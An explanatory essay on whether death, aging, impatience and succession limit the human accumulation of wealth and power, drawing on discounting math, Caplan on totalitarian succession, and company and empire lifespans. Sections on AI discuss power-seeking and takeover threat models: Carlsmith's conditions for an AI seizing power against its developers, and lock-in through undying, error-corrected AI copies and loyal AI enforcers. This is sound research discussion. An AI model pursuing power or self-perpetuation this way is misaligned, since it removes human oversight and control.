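# Mortality, Aging and Short Time Horizons as Limits on Human Wealth and Power

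## How a finite life could limit wealth and power

Mortality, aging and short time horizons may limit accumulation, the growth over time of a person's, family's or organization's wealth or power. At 2023 death rates, an American man can expect to live about 76 years and a woman about 81, according to the US Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table*. Within that span, a person has to learn, advance and build up wealth or power, usually with less energy towards the end, and then leave it to somebody else. Most people also care more about the near future than the distant one.

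Power here means the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and money and high office are two forms of it. Very few able people keep gathering power for as long as they can, even though it helps with so many things. Some are content with a comfortable income, some lose to rivals, and others grow old or die before they can gain more. It is hard to tell from observation how much of the limit comes from aging and death, because there are no ambitious people who don't age to compare with.

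### Useful to almost anyone, pursued by few

Philosophers who study artificial intelligence use the term "instrumental convergence" for the thesis that resources, survival and power help with almost any goal, so many different agents will tend to seek them. Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the best-known statement of the thesis, is mainly about future machines but also applies it to people. People usually gather far more than their biological needs require, and Bostrom attributed much of the surplus to social motives such as status, friends and influence.

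In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) made the idea more exact by defining an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. Survival is then a form of power almost by definition, because a dead agent can only do nothing, while a living one can do nothing and usually has other options. Extra money similarly adds power if it improves the agent's chances of getting whatever it might want. But most real choices add some options and remove others, and Tarsney proved that no general ranking of options by power can predict what an agent with unknown goals will choose in every case. Gallow is more sceptical in *Instrumental Divergence*, granting that rational agents with randomly selected desires would lean towards preserving those desires and leaving less to chance, but not counting power-seeking among the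 convergent goals.

People also do not always pursue power that they would find useful. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that money would help with many goals, yet most people would not rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also value fairness and other people's welfare. Very few seek control over the whole world, and Thorstad thinks this is only partly because they expect to fail, since most find the prospect unappealing. Tarsney adds that near-absolute power would tempt most rational agents, but that pursuing power in a world of many rivals carries great risks and means giving up the chance of a quiet private life.

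So a short life may explain why people never had some ambitions, but it is one of several possible explanations.

### Four channels

A finite life could limit the accumulation of wealth and power in four ways: through death, declining vigor, impatience and succession. These tend to occur together in a person's life, which makes them easy to confuse.

Death can limit wealth and power in two ways. It ends a person's career, whether or not they ever considered dying. It also discourages people from starting long projects, since they have less reason to work for a reward they may not live to enjoy. Only this second effect depends on the planning horizon, meaning how far into the future an agent cares about consequences and acts on them.

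Aging can limit a person's wealth and power before death does, by reducing their vigor. A person of seventy may have decades of contacts and capital but work fewer hours, learn more slowly or take fewer risks than at forty. Curing old age without preventing accidental death would prevent this decline but leave some risk of death.

Impatience is a preference for having things sooner, and even an immortal agent can have it. Bostrom gives the extreme example of a superintelligent agent without rivals that might still not develop a valuable technology because it discounted the future too steeply for the investment to be worthwhile. An immortal human who was equally impatient would also neglect long-term investments.

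Many people want to leave their wealth or position to others. This bequest motive extends their planning horizon past their own death, so someone who built a firm, fortune or political position may care about the next century. But the founder still has to find an heir in the family who is able and willing to carry on. Rulers face a harder problem, because a capable successor, once named, has a reason to seize power early. This succession problem would remain even if the founder were perfectly patient and stayed vigorous until death.

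How much death matters to a person, and how much their heirs do, depends on how much they care about what comes after. If they care nothing for it, death ends all value and the quality of their heirs is irrelevant. Death matters much less to a devoted dynast, for whom nearly everything depends on the heirs.

### The risk of death as a form of discounting

Economists usually describe patience with a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a person values a reward one period from now relative to the same reward now. Under exponential discounting, the weight shrinks by the same proportion every period, so a reward t periods away gets a weight of γ^t. With γ = 0.97 per year, 100 dollars next year are worth 97 now, and 100 dollars in two years are worth about 94.

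A constant risk of death has the same mathematical form. The hazard rate is the chance per year of dying, or of losing office, given survival so far. If it is h every year, the chance of being alive after t years is (1 − h)^t. A person who values rewards only while alive multiplies the two, and the weight becomes:

w(t) = [γ(1 − h)]^t

Adding the weights for all years from now on gives a rough effective horizon, the number of full-value years the whole future is worth. The sum is 1 / [1 − γ(1 − h)]. For a perfectly patient person (γ = 1) with a 2% hazard, it is 1/0.02, or 50 years. Adding 3% impatience reduces it to about 20 years. The present value of a reward of 100 falls as follows.

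| Years until the reward | 2% death hazard only | 2% hazard and 3% impatience |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82 | 60 |
| 20 | 67 | 36 |
| 50 | 36 | 8 |
| 100 | 13 | 0.6 |

Mortality risk and impatience are hard to tell apart from outside because an observer sees only the combined rate at which a person discounts the future. Someone who refuses a thirty-year investment may be afraid of dying first or may just want the money now. Halevy (2005), in *Diminishing Impatience*, credits the economist Menahem Yaari's 1965 work with the insight that mortality risk and impatience enter a person's choices symmetrically.

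The constant hazard is a convenient but unrealistic assumption. In the version that the economist Olivier Blanchard introduced in 1985, a Johns Hopkins University teaching page explains, someone who has lived a thousand years is no more likely to die next year than someone born yesterday. Real hazards rise steeply with age. In the Social Security Administration's figures for 2023, a man's chance of dying within the year is 0.3% at 40, 2% at 68 and 5.6% at 80. Women reach 2% at about 73. A man of 27 has 50 years left on average, which matches the simple model, but the model gets the spread of ages at death wrong. He has about a 74% chance of reaching 70 and a 1% chance of reaching 100, while a constant 2% hazard would give him 42% and 23%.

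During the years when most people build careers, the risk of death adds only a few tenths of a percentage point to the yearly discount rate. At age 40, an impatience rate of 3% a year would outweigh it roughly ten to one. The risk of dying therefore gives a forty-year-old little reason to avoid a ten-year project, but much more reason to avoid a seventy-year one. For a man of eighty, the yearly risk of death is higher than the 3% impatience rate.

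Discounting does not stop expansion by itself. Bostrom gives the example of an agent that sends out probes to gather resources across space. The gains from a probe launched far in the future count for almost nothing today, but so do the resources spent on it, and the agent still has reason to launch it when the time comes. The effect of discounting depends on the delay between investment and return. If a project requires an investment of 10 now and returns 100 in sixty years, the return is worth about 30 to a patient person with a 2% hazard, who would accept the project. With 3% impatience added, the return is worth less than 5, and the same person would turn it down. If the return came after two years, the person would accept in both cases, and would keep accepting such projects year after year. Short horizons should therefore discourage cathedrals and basic research far more than quick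 deals, and someone can still grow very rich through a long series of quick deals.

### Plans that reverse

Under exponential discounting, a person who prefers the larger, later of two rewards today will still prefer it as the dates approach. Real people may not be this consistent. Cheung (2024) notes that under any other form of discounting, people may change their minds without learning anything new.

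The main alternative in psychology is hyperbolic discounting, which is steep for short delays and shallow for long ones. Its usual formula is:

V = A / (1 + kD)

Here V is the present value, A the amount, D the delay and k a measure of impatience. If k = 1 per year, a person choosing between 100 now and 150 in a year values the 150 at 150/2 = 75, and so takes the 100. If both rewards come ten years later, the 100 is worth 100/11, about 9.1, and the 150 is worth 150/12 = 12.5, so the person prefers to wait for the 150. As the dates approach, the two are worth the same when the smaller reward is a year away, and after that the person prefers the smaller one. An exponential discounter with any γ above two thirds would choose the 150 in both cases.

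The psychologist Ainslie, who helped to establish the hyperbolic discount curve in 1975, describes experiments in which animals pecked for delayed rewards and the value of a reward was roughly inversely proportional to its delay. This kind of discounting could hinder accumulation even among people who plan far ahead. They may sincerely plan to save, invest or train a successor in ten years, but then spend the money or postpone retirement when the time comes. How much people behave this way, and whether it keeps them poorer, are empirical questions.

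Mortality and hyperbolic discounting may also be connected. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* sets out an argument by the biologist Peter Sozou. Someone who knows the hazard that a future reward will fail to appear should discount it exponentially. Someone who doesn't know the hazard should average over the possible rates, and the average of many exponential curves can be exactly a hyperbola, because surviving for a long time is evidence that the hazard was low all along. Apparent weakness of will could therefore be sensible caution about promises. However, Halevy proved that a person with consistent preferences will show the falling impatience of hyperbolic discounting only if the hazard falls over time, and human mortality rises after childhood. The argument therefore fits broken promises better than death, for which it needs an extra assumption,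 such as that people start out unsure how frail they are and learn from surviving.

### What compounding does with time

The strongest reason to think that a longer life would matter is compound growth. At 5% a year after inflation, a fortune multiplies about 7 times over a 40-year career. Over 200 years, or five such careers, it multiplies about 17,000 times. A fortune that lost half its value at each of the four handovers between careers would still multiply about 1,100 times.

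Historical returns offer some support for rates of this kind. According to UBS's *A look back in history to navigate uncertain markets* (2026), a dollar invested in American shares in 1900 had grown to 3,296 dollars in real terms by the end of 2025. But that figure assumes the investor reinvested everything in what turned out to be one of the century's most successful markets. Investment Officer puts the American return at 6.6% a year since 1900 and also mentions permanent losses, including in Russia. Funds Society quotes the finance professor Paul Marsh on a global return of 3.5% a year for this century. At that rate, a fortune would grow roughly 970-fold in 200 years, or about 17-fold if the owner spent 2% of it each year.

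Even a small yearly loss to spending or taxes removes most of the gain from compounding, so a fortune can keep growing quickly for two centuries only if several conditions hold throughout. The owner has to keep spending and taxes well below returns and avoid any single loss large enough to wipe out the fortune. Property law has to survive wars and revolutions. The economy also has to be large enough to absorb the fortune's growth. If output grows at 2% a year and a fortune at 5%, a fortune equal to a thousandth of yearly output grows to a third of yearly output after 200 years, and it would attract the attention of rivals and tax collectors long before then. The growth of political power is even harder to estimate, because power has no published rate of return.

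Old fortunes have mostly failed to meet these conditions. Haghani and White (2023) begin *The Missing Billionaires* with Cornelius Vanderbilt, the shipping and rail magnate who died in 1877 as the richest man in the world. If his heirs had held a diversified set of American companies, spent 2% a year and paid their taxes, each living descendant would have more than $5 billion. Instead, the family had spent most of the money within 70 years. On the book's summary page, Elm Wealth, their investment firm, estimates that the great fortunes of a century ago would have produced tens of thousands of billionaire heirs if they had been managed prudently, but it finds none on current rich lists. Haghani and White blame bad decisions about risk and spending. An immortal Vanderbilt could have made the same mistakes, so the case is weaker evidence that death limits wealth than it first appears.

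One lifetime is enough to become extremely rich, and most of today's richest people did so without waiting for investments to compound. Fortune (2026) counts about 4,000 billionaires worldwide, and its source, the research firm Altrata, expects well over half of future billionaires to be self-made. A million dollars growing at 5% a year takes about 142 years to become a billion, but founders get there in a few decades by building companies whose value grows far faster than the market. A limited lifespan matters more after the fortune is made. Altrata expects billionaires to pass $6.6 trillion to roughly 5,000 spouses and children over the coming decade, and each transfer gives a fortune to someone who may not share the founder's skill or aims.

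People who accept this arithmetic still draw opposite conclusions from it. Some hold that death and succession keep ambition in check, so an agent free of both could keep accumulating wealth and power with no natural stopping point. Others hold that competition, law, scruples and lack of interest stop nearly everyone long before old age does. A third argument is that long time horizons make rulers and rivals more restrained, because those who expect to be around for decades have more to lose from plunder and war.

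## The view that death and succession hold ambition in check

If mortality limits ambition, the effect should be easiest to see in people who faced few other limits. Joseph Stalin and Mao Zedong answered to no courts or voters and ruled until they died. Both of their systems became less brutal within a few years of their deaths. "The Totalitarian Threat", economist Bryan Caplan's chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), draws heavily on these two cases and is still the usual starting point for this view.

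### Caplan's argument

Caplan writes about totalitarian governments, which try to remake human behavior. Because most people resist this, such governments need an all-embracing ideology, a single party, police terror and control of the economy. Ordinary authoritarian governments have often lasted a long time, but the main totalitarian ones did not. Hitler's government fell in under thirteen years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died in 1953, and China began to move away from Maoism soon after Mao died in 1976.

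Caplan favors the view that these regimes could have lasted much longer. Only military defeat removed the Nazis. Hitler had no serious opposition at home, and his generals wanted a less aggressive foreign policy, so he could probably have stayed in power for life by avoiding the war. Caplan concludes that totalitarianism ended in the Soviet Union and China because new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth to maintain it. He rejects economic failure as the explanation because Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions, and reform came when conditions were comparatively good.

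That makes succession the weak point. Nikita Khrushchev, who won the struggle to replace Stalin, kept the basic structure of the state but released most of the slave laborers and let some anti-Stalinist writing appear. He also demoralized the party faithful by admitting that Stalin had been a tyrant. The colleagues who later removed him stopped the public discussion of past crimes but did not bring back mass murder. As that generation aged, the party had trouble finding a reliable veteran of the Stalin years to lead it, and in 1985 it appointed the 54-year-old Mikhail Gorbachev. His moderate reforms got out of control, and the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. In China, Deng Xiaoping won a brief power struggle, in practice returned farming to private hands, and reduced the place of Maoist ideology in daily life.

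Caplan thinks that new leaders were often less fanatical than the old ones because they could see that people in other countries were richer and happier. News from abroad leaked in despite the censors, and senior officials, who were the most likely to travel, lost faith in their own system. A regime could prevent such doubts in its future leaders by closing its borders, as North Korea and Communist Albania did. But a closed country cannot borrow ideas, and it eventually falls so far behind its neighbors that they can remove its government at little risk to themselves. Totalitarian rulers therefore had to choose between unreliable successors and stagnation.

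A world government could free these regimes from that choice, because it would leave no richer neighbor to envy or fear. So could any technology that solves the succession problem. Caplan doubts that better surveillance of the public would help them much, because the real danger came from hidden sceptics inside the party. He worries more about brain scans or genetic tests that could keep such people out of office, and about longer lives for rulers. He thinks it reasonable to believe that Stalin and Mao would still be in power if medicine had been able to keep them in peak condition.

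Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and then last for at least another thousand. His estimate is 25% if the number of independent countries falls to one, and 0.1% if the number does not fall at all. He gives no separate figure for life extension, but says a world where people lived forever would make stable totalitarianism "a little more likely to emerge". By his account, competition between countries restrains tyrants much more than their mortality does. The careers organization 80,000 Hours, in *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, considers the risk much lower than 5% because most long-lasting regimes would not be truly perpetual. Part of this disagreement is about what they are estimating, since Caplan only requires the regime to last a thousand years.

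### How much the two cases can support

Caplan admits that he has very few observations, and he counts the whole collapse of the Soviet bloc as roughly one. Nazi Germany never reached a succession. His argument about succession therefore depends mostly on what followed Stalin's death in 1953 and Mao's in 1976, and newer research has revised the accounts of both.

Joseph Torigian, who wrote a book on the power struggles that Khrushchev and Deng won, summarized his findings in a Democracy Paradox interview, *Deng Xiaoping is Not Who You Think He is* (2023). He found that policy had little to do with their victories, contrary to the usual story that they were reformers who won because other leaders preferred their policies. Both men had the army's support, used compromising material against their rivals and bent ambiguous party rules. After the Cultural Revolution, Mao's last great campaign,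 Chinese leaders broadly agreed that drastic change was needed. Mao's chosen successor, Hua Guofeng, had already begun some of the economic opening for which Deng later took the credit.

This weakens Caplan's suggestion that Mao could have made continuity more likely by having suspected reformers such as Deng killed. If even Hua was ready for reform, killing Deng might not have preserved Maoism. The same evidence supports the broader claim about death, because serious reform seems to have had to wait until Mao died, whoever came next. Torigian says that Mao himself understood what a disaster the Cultural Revolution had been and asked Deng in 1975 to repair the damage, but then grew afraid that Deng was going too far. Torigian does not call the reforms inevitable, since the leaders disagreed about how far and how fast to go.

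The Soviet case also shows that a ruler's death may do little to reduce the power of the office. In 1957, four years after Stalin died, most members of the Presidium, the party's top body, tried to remove Khrushchev, arguing that he was creating a new dictatorship. Torigian thinks he was. Khrushchev defeated them with the help of the secret police and the defense minister.

Caplan later gave a different reason for expecting milder successors in a reply to readers on Econlib, an economics blog. He argued that revolutions select for bloodthirsty, risk-taking true believers, while established regimes attract squeamish, risk-averse opportunists. On this account, a country's prospects are bleak until the founding generation has died, and they usually improve afterwards. But he also wrote that China was "amazingly lucky" to get Deng rather than a second Maoist fanatic, which suggests that Mao's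 death made moderation possible but did not guarantee it.

North Korea is the hardest case for the theory. By the time of Caplan's post on Econlib (2012), the Kim family had ruled for 64 years and had survived the Korean War, the loss of Soviet energy subsidies and the deaths of two leaders. According to *Pyongyang's Survival Strategy*, speculation about collapse grew when the less charismatic Kim Jong-il succeeded his father in 1994, and in 1997 a team of American officials and outside experts predicted that the regime would fall within five years. Caplan argues that the dynasty is durable but not necessarily stable, because its control is so tight that nobody knows whether it could survive reform. That is fair, but the argument about death depends only on whether a regime can outlive its leader, as this one did twice.

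North Korea's Kims also prepared for succession. *Evidence from North Korea*, a study of 1,573 leadership events between 1994 and 2011, treats Kim Jong-il's stroke as a sudden shock that made him prepare for his succession. It argues that dictators in this position build a power base for the heir among elites outside their own inner circle. In *The Khrushchev Succession Problem*, the political scientist Myron Rush had argued more generally that a personal dictatorship is certain to face a succession crisis, and that this prospect influences the dictator's rule well in advance. Preparing for death takes effort and perhaps reduces a ruler's security, but it can work.

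North Korea has also weakened Caplan's prediction that neighbors would overwhelm closed countries in the long run. In a later interview on the Utilitarian Podcast, he said that nuclear weapons might give the North Korean dictatorship "near immortality", and he gave Kim Jong-un an 80% chance of ruling until death.

Older history offers evidence on both sides. Nearly all the tyrants of ancient Greece, who ruled their cities outside the traditional constitution, hoped to turn their personal power into a lasting family kingship. *Fireside Friday* (2021), a post on the history blog ACOUP, reports that they all failed, but that kings had a very different record in managing succession. Death seems most dangerous to power that depends on one person and has no accepted rule of succession.

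### Agents that can be copied

Caplan was thinking of human rulers who take better medicine. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-In*, extended the argument to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They ask whether such systems could enable lock-in, where one set of values or rulers stays in control for a very long time. They focus on what would be feasible and mostly leave aside how likely anyone is to bring lock-in about.

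No government has lasted anything like that long, which seems to count against them. In response, Finnveden and colleagues list four things that have brought down or changed governments and argue that each could stop operating.

| Past source of instability | Why it might stop |
|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | A world government would have no foreign rivals |
| Aging and death | AGI systems need not age or die |
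| New technologies that favor new values | Inventions run out, or one coalition is too strong for them to matter |
| Internal rebellion | Loyal AI systems replace the soldiers and officials who might rebel |

The effects of aging and death include the succession problem of dictators, the slow replacement of one generation of voters by the next, and changes in people's values as they grow older. It is unclear how much these effects have mattered. Caplan thinks succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and China, while Anders Sandberg's analysis suggests that dictators who did not age would last only about four years longer on average.

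An AI system could avoid death because its mind is digital information, which a machine can copy exactly and keep in several places. Individual copies still suffer small errors, but a computer can correct these by comparing the copies. Suppose each copy of a stored digit has a 1% chance of going wrong in a year, and a machine compares the copies annually and restores any that disagree with the majority. The majority will be wrong about once in 3,400 years with three copies, and about once in 100,000 years with five. The method fails if errors happen together, as when an earthquake destroys a whole data center, so the copies have to be far apart. An assassin would then need to find and destroy all of them.

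Even an AI system that can be stored perfectly has to keep learning when it acts in the world, and if its values are spread through its habits of thought, as they seem to be in people, new experience may change them. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could wake an unaltered copy of the original system to judge difficult decisions, regularly reset its working systems, or take a majority vote among systems with different experiences. In the extreme, it could forbid the kinds of thinking that might change its values. They are less certain about this than about storage, but still think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to. They assume that somebody has already learned how to give AI systems the intended goals.

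Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, calls death a "natural brake" on how long any set of values or power structure can last. It describes a scenario in which Stalin could upload his mind in the 1950s and fill the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. He would not have needed an heir, and he would have had few subordinates with different aims to fear.

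The economist Robin Hanson made the main objection in Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of MacAskill's earlier book. Firms, cities and nations can outlive their members, yet their values often change greatly. Individual people also change their values within one lifetime. Immortality does not put anyone in charge either, because it is easy to imagine many immortals competing with each other. Mortal people run firms and nations, and each new generation brings its own views, which weakens that example. Hanson's point about competition is harder to answer. Starting from an institution that already dominates the world, Finnveden and his colleagues explain how it could stay dominant, but they do not show that an agent that cannot die would become dominant in the first place.

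### Enough time to gain power and use it

In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) comes closer to that question by asking what must be true of an AI agent before it would try to take power against its developers' wishes. The agent must be able to make plans and carry them out. It must also have what Carlsmith calls an adequate time horizon, which means it cares about consequences far enough ahead for the attempt to succeed and for it to use the power for whatever it wanted. An agent that has ten minutes to finish a coding task may have no time to hack into extra computers, even if they would help.

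How far ahead an agent must care about results depends on how quickly it can gain power and use it. If a plan takes forty years to bring control of an industry and another twenty to achieve anything with it, the agent has to care about results sixty years away. A woman of fifty has no reason to start unless she cares strongly about what she leaves to her heirs, who would have to finish the plan. An agent that doesn't die could finish it itself, but it would meet Carlsmith's condition only if it cared about a result that distant.

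Carlsmith argues that even an agent with a long horizon will seek power only if that is its best option overall. This depends on how satisfied it is with the alternative, how much it wants the power, how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get it, its chance of success and how bad failure would be. He compares the agent to an employee who could steal $10 million from her company with a 50% chance of getting away with it. She may refuse because she likes her job, thinks theft is wrong or fears prison. Such reasons become unimportant only when taking power is so easy that the agent hardly risks failure and can choose a method it does not mind.

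People's restraint is weak evidence about how agents that do not die would behave, because some of that restraint may come from lack of time. A person who is content with a modest position and an ambitious person who expects to die too soon will both turn down a bid for power that would take sixty years. If they would refuse equally often, the refusal alone does not help an observer tell which kind of person refused, or what that person would do with another thousand years.

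The inference applies only to slow projects. A short life cannot explain why people refuse quick gains, such as the money from the bank robbery in Thorstad's example. Stalin and Mao also do not show that a short life makes people less ambitious, since both kept and used enormous power into old age, until their deaths ended it.

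## The view that other limits stop people first

A competing view is that most people stop accumulating wealth or power long before age or death could stop them, so removing mortality would change little. The usual explanations are rivals, law and lack of interest. A lawyer who settles into a comfortable practice at 45 may have thirty working years left and still choose not to spend them building a national firm. Having three hundred years instead would probably not change her choice.

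### Why people leave useful power alone

Thorstad supplies much of the reasoning for this view, although he is arguing about AI systems. He separates three claims that people often treat as one: that power would help with a wide range of goals, that many agents will therefore pursue it, and that many will pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity. Each claim needs its own argument, since people who would like more money still do not rob banks.

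Almost everyone wants some money, but far fewer people seek great power at serious expense to others, and hardly any seek permanent control over humanity. Thorstad thinks many people find world domination unappealing, and those people would not start wanting it if they had more time. But he offers this as an observation about normal people, without survey evidence, and some of them may have stopped wanting such power because they could never have it.

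AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, an essay by the researcher Katja Grace, puts more weight on the effort and resources that gaining power requires. Grace would like some good romance, and control of the universe might help a little if it took no effort. But it would take so much that she considers it a laughable way to pursue that goal or almost any other human goal. A longer life would make the attempt easier, because an immortal could spend centuries on it, but it would have to become much easier still to be worthwhile for most of the things people want.

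### Organizations as a test

There are no ageless people to study, but many companies, states, churches and universities outlive their members. A company can replace tired managers with younger ones and keep its capital together without needing an heir. If death and declining vigor were the main limits on accumulation, at least one of these organizations should have kept growing until it dominated the rest, but none has. English monasteries gathered land for centuries before Henry VIII took it within a few years.

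Grace uses companies in a similar way, replacing "AI system" with "corporation" in the standard argument that AI systems will seize control of the future. Most of the steps still seem to work, yet people do not generally expect corporations to end human control of the world. *Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, a reply to Grace, objects that the American and Chinese governments are a better test because they are far more powerful than any company. That seems right, but no government has come to rule the world either.

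An organization's hazard rate at different ages gives a more exact test than the absence of a world ruler. The table shows calculations for three hypothetical cases.

| Yearly hazard | Chance that a new state lasts 100 years | Chance that a 200-year-old state lasts another 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Falls from 0.6% to 0.1% over 200 years, then stays level | 62% | 90% |
| Constant at 0.35% | 70% | 70% |
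| Rises from 0.1% to 0.6% over 200 years, then stays level | 80% | 55% |

A falling hazard would suggest that wealth, allies and experience build up over time and protect whoever holds them, as one would expect if time were the main thing ambitious people lacked. Under a constant hazard, an old organization is as likely to fail as a new one. A rising hazard would mean that organizations age in their own way, although they don't have to die.

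### How long companies last

*The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) studied more than 25,000 companies on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009. It counted a company as born when it first reported sales in a financial database and as dead when it stopped reporting them. Some earlier theories predicted that young firms would die most often because they lack experience and relationships, while others predicted that old firms would because they accumulate rules and habits that make change difficult.

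The companies died at a nearly constant rate whatever their age, except that fewer than expected died in their first few years on the market. Half were gone after about a decade. The lowest estimate of this half-life, seven years, leaves out companies that were still alive when the records ended, and the estimates that include them run from about 10 to 12 years. A ten-year half-life means an annual risk of death of almost 7%, slightly higher than that of an 80-year-old American man. Companies that were larger at the start tended to last longer, so size may offer some protection.

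A company's death is often much less final than a person's. Mergers and acquisitions accounted for 45% of the deaths, and in those cases the business usually continued under another owner. Bankruptcy and liquidation accounted for only 8%. If companies could die only in those two ways, their half-life would be more than a century, though that is probably an overestimate because some of the companies that were bought were already failing. The ten-year figure is therefore a better measure of how long a company stays independent than of how long its wealth survives.

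Some companies could also be aging even though the average hazard is flat. Suppose half of all companies have a 5% chance of dying each year and the other half 20%. Even if no company becomes safer, the average hazard falls from 12.5% to about 7% over ten years, because most of the fragile companies die. If the real average stays flat despite this sorting, individual companies may be growing weaker as they get older. Either way, the figures are not evidence that a typical company becomes safer with age.

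Daepp and colleagues calculate that if 10% of companies disappeared each year, none of 100 million should reach age 200. Yet several companies in Japan and Europe are older than that. Kongo Gumi, a Japanese temple builder founded in 578, went into liquidation in 2006. If its capital had grown 1% a year over those 1,428 years, it would have multiplied about 1.5 million times. But the company was still a modest builder at the end, so even an extremely long life was not enough for it to accumulate great wealth.

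### How long states and empires last

States last much longer than companies, and researchers disagree about whether they age. In 2011 the scientist Samuel Arbesman examined about forty ancient empires and found that their risk of ending did not change with age. They lasted around 220 years on average. Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, repeated the analysis with 168 empires from the past five thousand years and found the same pattern, with an average of 298 years. At that constant risk, about six of the 168 would be expected to last longer than a thousand years. The five longest-lived, including Elam in ancient Iran and the Republic of Venice, all did.

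In *The vulnerability of aging states*, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) reached a different result for premodern states in general. In two databases, one with 324 states and the other with 291, the risk that a state would end rose steeply for about two centuries after its formation and then leveled off, so a few can last for millennia. A person's risk of death, by contrast, doubles every six or seven years, according to Washington State University's account of the study.

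Some of the disagreement may come from how studies define an end. Ciliberti's data treat the Roman and Byzantine empires as one long empire but every Chinese dynasty as a separate one. In BBC's *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025), Luke Kemp, who worked on the Scheffer study, says an ending could be anything from a coup to the loss of government and writing. Historians also dispute many dates, so the team tried both early and late estimates. CSER, a research center in Cambridge, describes a stricter version of their data that counts a state as ended only if it lost its independence for more than 25 years. Ciliberti found no significant departure from a constant hazard, but 168 empires may be too few to reveal a moderate rise in the hazard.

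Neither study found that states become safer as they grow older, which is a problem for the view that lack of time is the main limit. A state can survive without growing, however, and Ciliberti also looked at size, measured roughly by the number of modern countries within an empire's territory. On average, empires were already at about two thirds of their maximum size when the records began. Those that lasted less than three centuries grew by about half, stayed at that size and then ended abruptly. The longer-lived ones usually shrank somewhat first but were still large when they collapsed.

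Ciliberti explains the leveling off with a model in which an empire expands along its borders while its neighbors push back. For the average empire, the model reduces to a standard equation for limited growth:

dX/dt = αX(1 − X/K)

Here X is the empire's size, α is its natural growth rate and K is the ceiling that its neighbors impose. The best fit puts α at about 1.1% a year and K at about eight modern countries. Without neighbors, an empire growing at that rate would become about 27 times larger over an empire's average lifespan. If the model is right, neighbors stopped most empires from growing long before those empires ended. But other causes, such as the difficulty of governing distant provinces, would also fit a curve of this shape, so the data are stronger evidence for a ceiling than for neighbors as its cause.

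### Organizations still depend on mortal people

People who blame mortality can reply that organizations are a poor test because their members still die, tire and discount the future. A chief executive who will retire in eight years may avoid starting a sixty-year project, and a successor with other aims may cancel one already under way. On this account, a company can legally exist forever but is still limited by the horizons of the people who run it. A reader commenting on Hanson's review at Overcoming Bias made a similar argument, that firms decay because founders leave, valuable know-how disappears, and arrogance, bureaucracy and complacency set in.

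If losing founders usually weakened a company badly, older companies would die more often, but Daepp and colleagues did not find that. The results for states fit the reply only a little better. Founders die within the first few decades, but a state's risk of ending kept rising for two centuries, or about seven generations. Scheffer and colleagues suggest environmental damage, growing complexity, inequality and extractive institutions as possible causes, all of which could weaken a state whose citizens never died. Family rule is the clearest exception, since dynasties tended to be shorter-lived, often because of succession disputes, according to the BBC. However, the aging pattern remained when the researchers excluded dynasties.

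Changing aims are a more serious problem for the test, because an organization can survive them and a list of lifespans would not show the change. Harvard's founders wanted to train Puritan ministers, and the university has since become extremely rich while pursuing quite different purposes. Its long life helped it accumulate wealth but did not give the founders lasting control over how that wealth was used. The history of organizations is therefore fairly weak evidence of what one agent could gain if it kept the same aims for four centuries.

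Values also change for reasons other than the replacement of members who die. *AGI and Lock-in* gives the example of agriculture, which brought people together in larger groups and probably made them more accepting of hierarchy. This might have changed people's values even if nobody had died. Organizations would also still face other human limits if nobody died. Employees can refuse orders, customers can leave, and members of a large group want different things. Grace lists two such limits as possible reasons why corporations have not taken over: they consist of people, who can restrain them, and they may not be coherent enough.

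Matthew Barnett made a similar point about coherence in a forum discussion of the philosopher Leonard Dung's paper *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* (shared by Leong, 2024). Barnett wrote that it is easy to identify a group of people who together hold more than 99% of the world's wealth. Such a group could take control if it united, but it has not done so, largely because its members are not coordinated. Dung replied that a single unified agent with enough power and no concern for other people probably would try. Evidence from organizations cannot settle the disagreement, because no organization has ever been that unified.

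Ryan Greenblatt suggested in the same discussion that groups in power could become immortal in future, with digital minds as members. Barnett doubted that any group would keep its form and power for a very long time without "changing, dying, or rotting". He accepted that advanced AI could make some kinds of lock-in more likely, but thought the more radical scenarios improbable. There is good evidence for his objection in the case of past organizations, which supports the reply that they were never stable agents. Barnett gave little evidence about groups of digital minds, but if his objection also holds for them, ending death would not be enough to produce a stable agent.

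Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes an institution that would come closer to a fair test. The institution's creators would write a constitution and give an advanced AI system the goal of enforcing it and the power to do so. If the system worked as they intended, the institution would no longer depend on each generation of officials to share its founders' aims. But it could still have neighbors, and in Ciliberti's model neighbors stopped empires from growing.

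## The view that long horizons make rulers and rivals more restrained

There is also a case that short lives are one reason people grab what they can, and that longer lives would give them more reason to hold back. The two views above differ on whether extra time would change what ambitious people do, but both assume that any change would be for the worse.

### Bandits who settle down

The economist Mancur Olson gave this argument its best-known form. In the 1920s, when warlords controlled much of China, one of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, taxed his territory heavily and used his army to destroy a wandering bandit called White Wolf. *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson, 1993) set out to explain why most people there apparently much preferred Feng, although he robbed them every year and White Wolf would soon have moved on.

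A roving bandit takes everything, because whatever he leaves will go to the next bandit. People who expect to lose their harvest stop planting, and soon there is little to steal. A bandit who seizes a territory and keeps other thieves out can collect again next year, so he takes only part of what people produce and leaves them a reason to work and invest. He also gains from keeping the peace and paying for public goods, since both raise the income he can tax. If he collects a third of any increase in national income, he gains by spending more on public goods until the last dollar he spends adds only three dollars to national income.

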